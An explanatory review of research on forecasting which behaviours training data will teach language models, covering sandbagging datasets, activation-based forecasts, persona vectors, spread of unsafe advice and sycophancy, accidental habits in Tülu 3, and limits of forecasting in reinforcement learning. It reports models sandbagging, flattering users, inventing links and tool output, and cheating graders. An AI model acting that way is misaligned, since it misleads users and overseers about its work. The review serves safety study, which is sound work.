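Chen and colleagues tested whether forecasts can help developers find which training examples to remove. Their test dataset was half harmless examples, a quarter sycophantic business advice, and a quarter coding answers showing *sandbagging*, or deliberately poor work. A language model found only 2% of the sandbagging examples without the forecasts and 21% with them, a large improvement that still left most of these examples undetected.

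They then applied the method to 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and removed 244 of them. In Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuning on the full set raised the average rate of bad answers by about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the filtered set and 4.1 when 244 conversations were removed at random. But in GPT-4.1, the rate rose less after random removal (0.7 points) than after removal based on the forecasts (1.2).

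The benefit of filtering in open-ended conversation is unclear. An auditing program called Petri held conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning their behaviour was from 1 to 10. The version trained on filtered data averaged 2.91 and the one trained on all the data averaged 2.95, which is too close to distinguish. The original model averaged 2.82. Perhaps there was little to remove, since UltraChat had already passed a moderation filter. When the researchers mixed in 10% sycophantic examples, filtering reduced the rise in bad multiple-choice answers by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

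### Looking inside the model before training

A reader of the text can't see how a particular network will process it, so several groups have tried to forecast from a model's internal activations instead. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, imitate the effect of training without doing any. They run the untrained model on the dataset and average its activations at the last token of each example, which gives a vector $h$ for every layer. Then they ask the model a test question and change its activations $a$ at each layer to

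$$\tilde a=a+c\,h,$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the change. If the altered model mentions pandas more often when asked for its favourite animal, they predict that fine-tuning on the dataset will have the same effect. The method takes roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

They tested it on data that looked neutral but carried a hidden preference, as in subliminal learning. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, when asked to read the data, detected anything. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

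| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are impressive because the text offers no visible clue. The third is in the right direction but misses an almost total change, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary data also nearly eliminated its preference for New York, so the fall probably came from something that fine-tuning does to this model whatever the data contain. Adding an average activation can't reproduce such an effect. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for $c$ and reported the best result. A developer would have to choose $c$ without knowing the outcome, so the method may do worse in practice.

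Another approach looks for a particular trait. According to Li and colleagues, *Persona Vectors* (2025) compares a model's activations under a system prompt asking for an evil character with those under one asking for a kind character. The difference gives a direction for the trait, and narrow fine-tuning moves the model along it. Developers could check a dataset for such directions before training, but they may need more than one direction for each trait. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from versions of OLMo-3.1-32B that were already misaligned. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

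Activations can also help to predict which questions a model will answer badly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on questions before harmful fine-tuning, then used them to predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation between questions. However, the researchers fitted them to scores from the fine-tuned model and tested them on other questions for the same model, so a developer would need to train the model before using this method. The distance measure from Li and colleagues doesn't need these scores because it only compares a question with the training prompts. But it could not reliably predict how paraphrasing a question or adding random tokens to it would change a model's answers.

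Zhang and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with pretrained models that had never received safety training. The two kinds of model tended to answer the same questions badly, but the correlation was only about 0.3. Different harmful datasets also produced different patterns of bad answers, whereas the patterns should have been nearly the same if fine-tuning only stripped away safety training.

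### Predicting how far a behaviour will spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* how much of a behaviour learned in one field will appear in others. They fine-tuned five models from four families on unsafe medical advice, unsafe advice about extreme sports, or sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, and measured how often each model showed the behaviour in the field it was trained on and in several others.

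The two rates followed a simple relationship. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training field and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another field, then approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=k+m\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to change. With the invented values $k=-0.5$ and $m=0.8$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe home-repair advice 31% of the time. If its medical rate were 90%, its home-repair rate would be 70%.

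Different models shared roughly the same line for each pair of fields. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth. In the median case, the predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo-3-7B. When it was trained on extreme sports, unsafe behaviour spread to its medical advice much less readily than in the other models, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39–0.66.

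So the spread is fairly predictable, but only once someone has trained the model and measured $p_{\text{in}}$. Before training, the line still shows which precautions are unlikely to help. Common ways to restrain fine-tuning, such as a lower learning rate, weight decay or LoRA, mostly moved models along the line. They reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour chiefly by making models learn less of it.

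Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope was typically 0.28 lower than when every layer was trained. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. Models were about as sycophantic in new fields as in the training field, as if they had learned a general habit of agreeing with the user. A developer therefore shouldn't expect sycophancy learned from legal questions to stay limited to law.

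### Accidental lessons in real training data

Most of these experiments use deliberately flawed data. Developers mostly build real post-training data with good intentions, but they assemble it from many separate collections, each with its own style. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show that models learn from accidental patterns in these collections. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data for Tülu 3, an open model, and 85% of these uses come from a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code.

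One collection taught Tülu 3 to correct users. About 250 of its examples ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject these false premises, but it also rejects some true ones, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To confirm the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models on different versions of the data. Removing the false-premise questions made the error less common, and so did adding questions with true premises. Commercial models make similar errors. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

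These are dispositions in the sense used here, though hardly drives. They are also good examples of unscored tendencies that correlate with what training imitates. Every training answer about James Watt was correct, so an auditor who judged the examples one at a time would have approved them all. The error arose because the data lacked similar questions with true premises. Murray and colleagues found this cause by starting from the error and searching the data for prompts that went with similar answers. Predicting such an error before training is harder, because a large dataset contains a huge number of correlations and most of them may never affect the model's behavior.

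In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used preference data to predict how training would change a model. They studied Dolci, a dataset from OLMo 3's developers that pairs chosen answers with rejected ones. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that tend to occur together. For every pair of answers, a feature scores +1 if it appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. A group of features with a high average score should become more common after training, much as the covariance rule implies for features that correlate with reward.

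They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after. Across groups of features, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each changed. For changes on particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%, partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The method also found behaviours in the chosen answers that the developers presumably never intended to teach. Some answers complied with unsafe requests, some flattered users who had speculative ideas about physics, and some added links on sensitive topics, which were almost always invented. The model did all of these things more often after training.

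This is the strongest evidence here in favour of reading an objective closely, but the 90% figure describes answers to prompts from Dolci itself. It doesn't show that the method would predict behaviour in situations unlike the training data, which is where emergent misalignment appears. The method could also miss the kind of sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced to the contrast between two teacher models, where the text contained no visible flattery. Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that it can be fixed. When Bhalla and colleagues adjusted the training to discourage four of the behaviours they had found in particular kinds of prompt, only the invented links declined by a statistically reliable amount.

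### Does any of this extend to reinforcement learning?

In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a forecaster can read the answers before training begins. In reinforcement learning, a forecaster can inspect the prompts and the scoring rule in advance, but not most of the text that will shape the model, because the model generates its answers during training and they depend on what it has learned by then. Chen and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the settings in which they have not tested their method.

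A natural substitute is to sample answers from the starting model, score them, and see which features correlate with high scores. Shapira and colleagues predicted the direction of sycophancy this way, although they tested the prediction by selecting among a model's answers rather than by training the model. This method should show which direction a tendency will move at first, according to the covariance rule, but not how far it will go.

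Rare behaviour is also hard to forecast. If a model cheats in one answer out of 1,000, a forecaster needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. A long training run can produce far more answers than that, and if cheating earns a high score, each instance makes the next more likely. The forecaster might therefore see no cheating in a model that will often cheat after a little more training.

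Murray and colleagues followed several of Tülu 3's accidental habits from SFT through DPO to the end of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some habits grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally did not disappear, and the researchers found no simple way to predict the changes.

Tülu 3 responded to mathematical questions written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, by trying to use a Python tool that it didn't have and inventing the tool's output. This habit lowered its accuracy, yet persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Reading the SFT data can identify habits that a model will bring into reinforcement learning, but can't predict how strong they will be at the end.

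Anthropic came closer to a forecast for reinforcement learning itself when it sorted its training environments by risk. The sorting correctly indicated where to look for grader awareness, but it didn't include a probability that could be scored against the results.

Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting from early checkpoints, so that developers could stop a bad run before it finishes. In the o3 experiments, beliefs about the grader already affected promise-breaking at the early checkpoint, which could have served as a warning. But developers could not have predicted from that single measurement how much the effect would grow.
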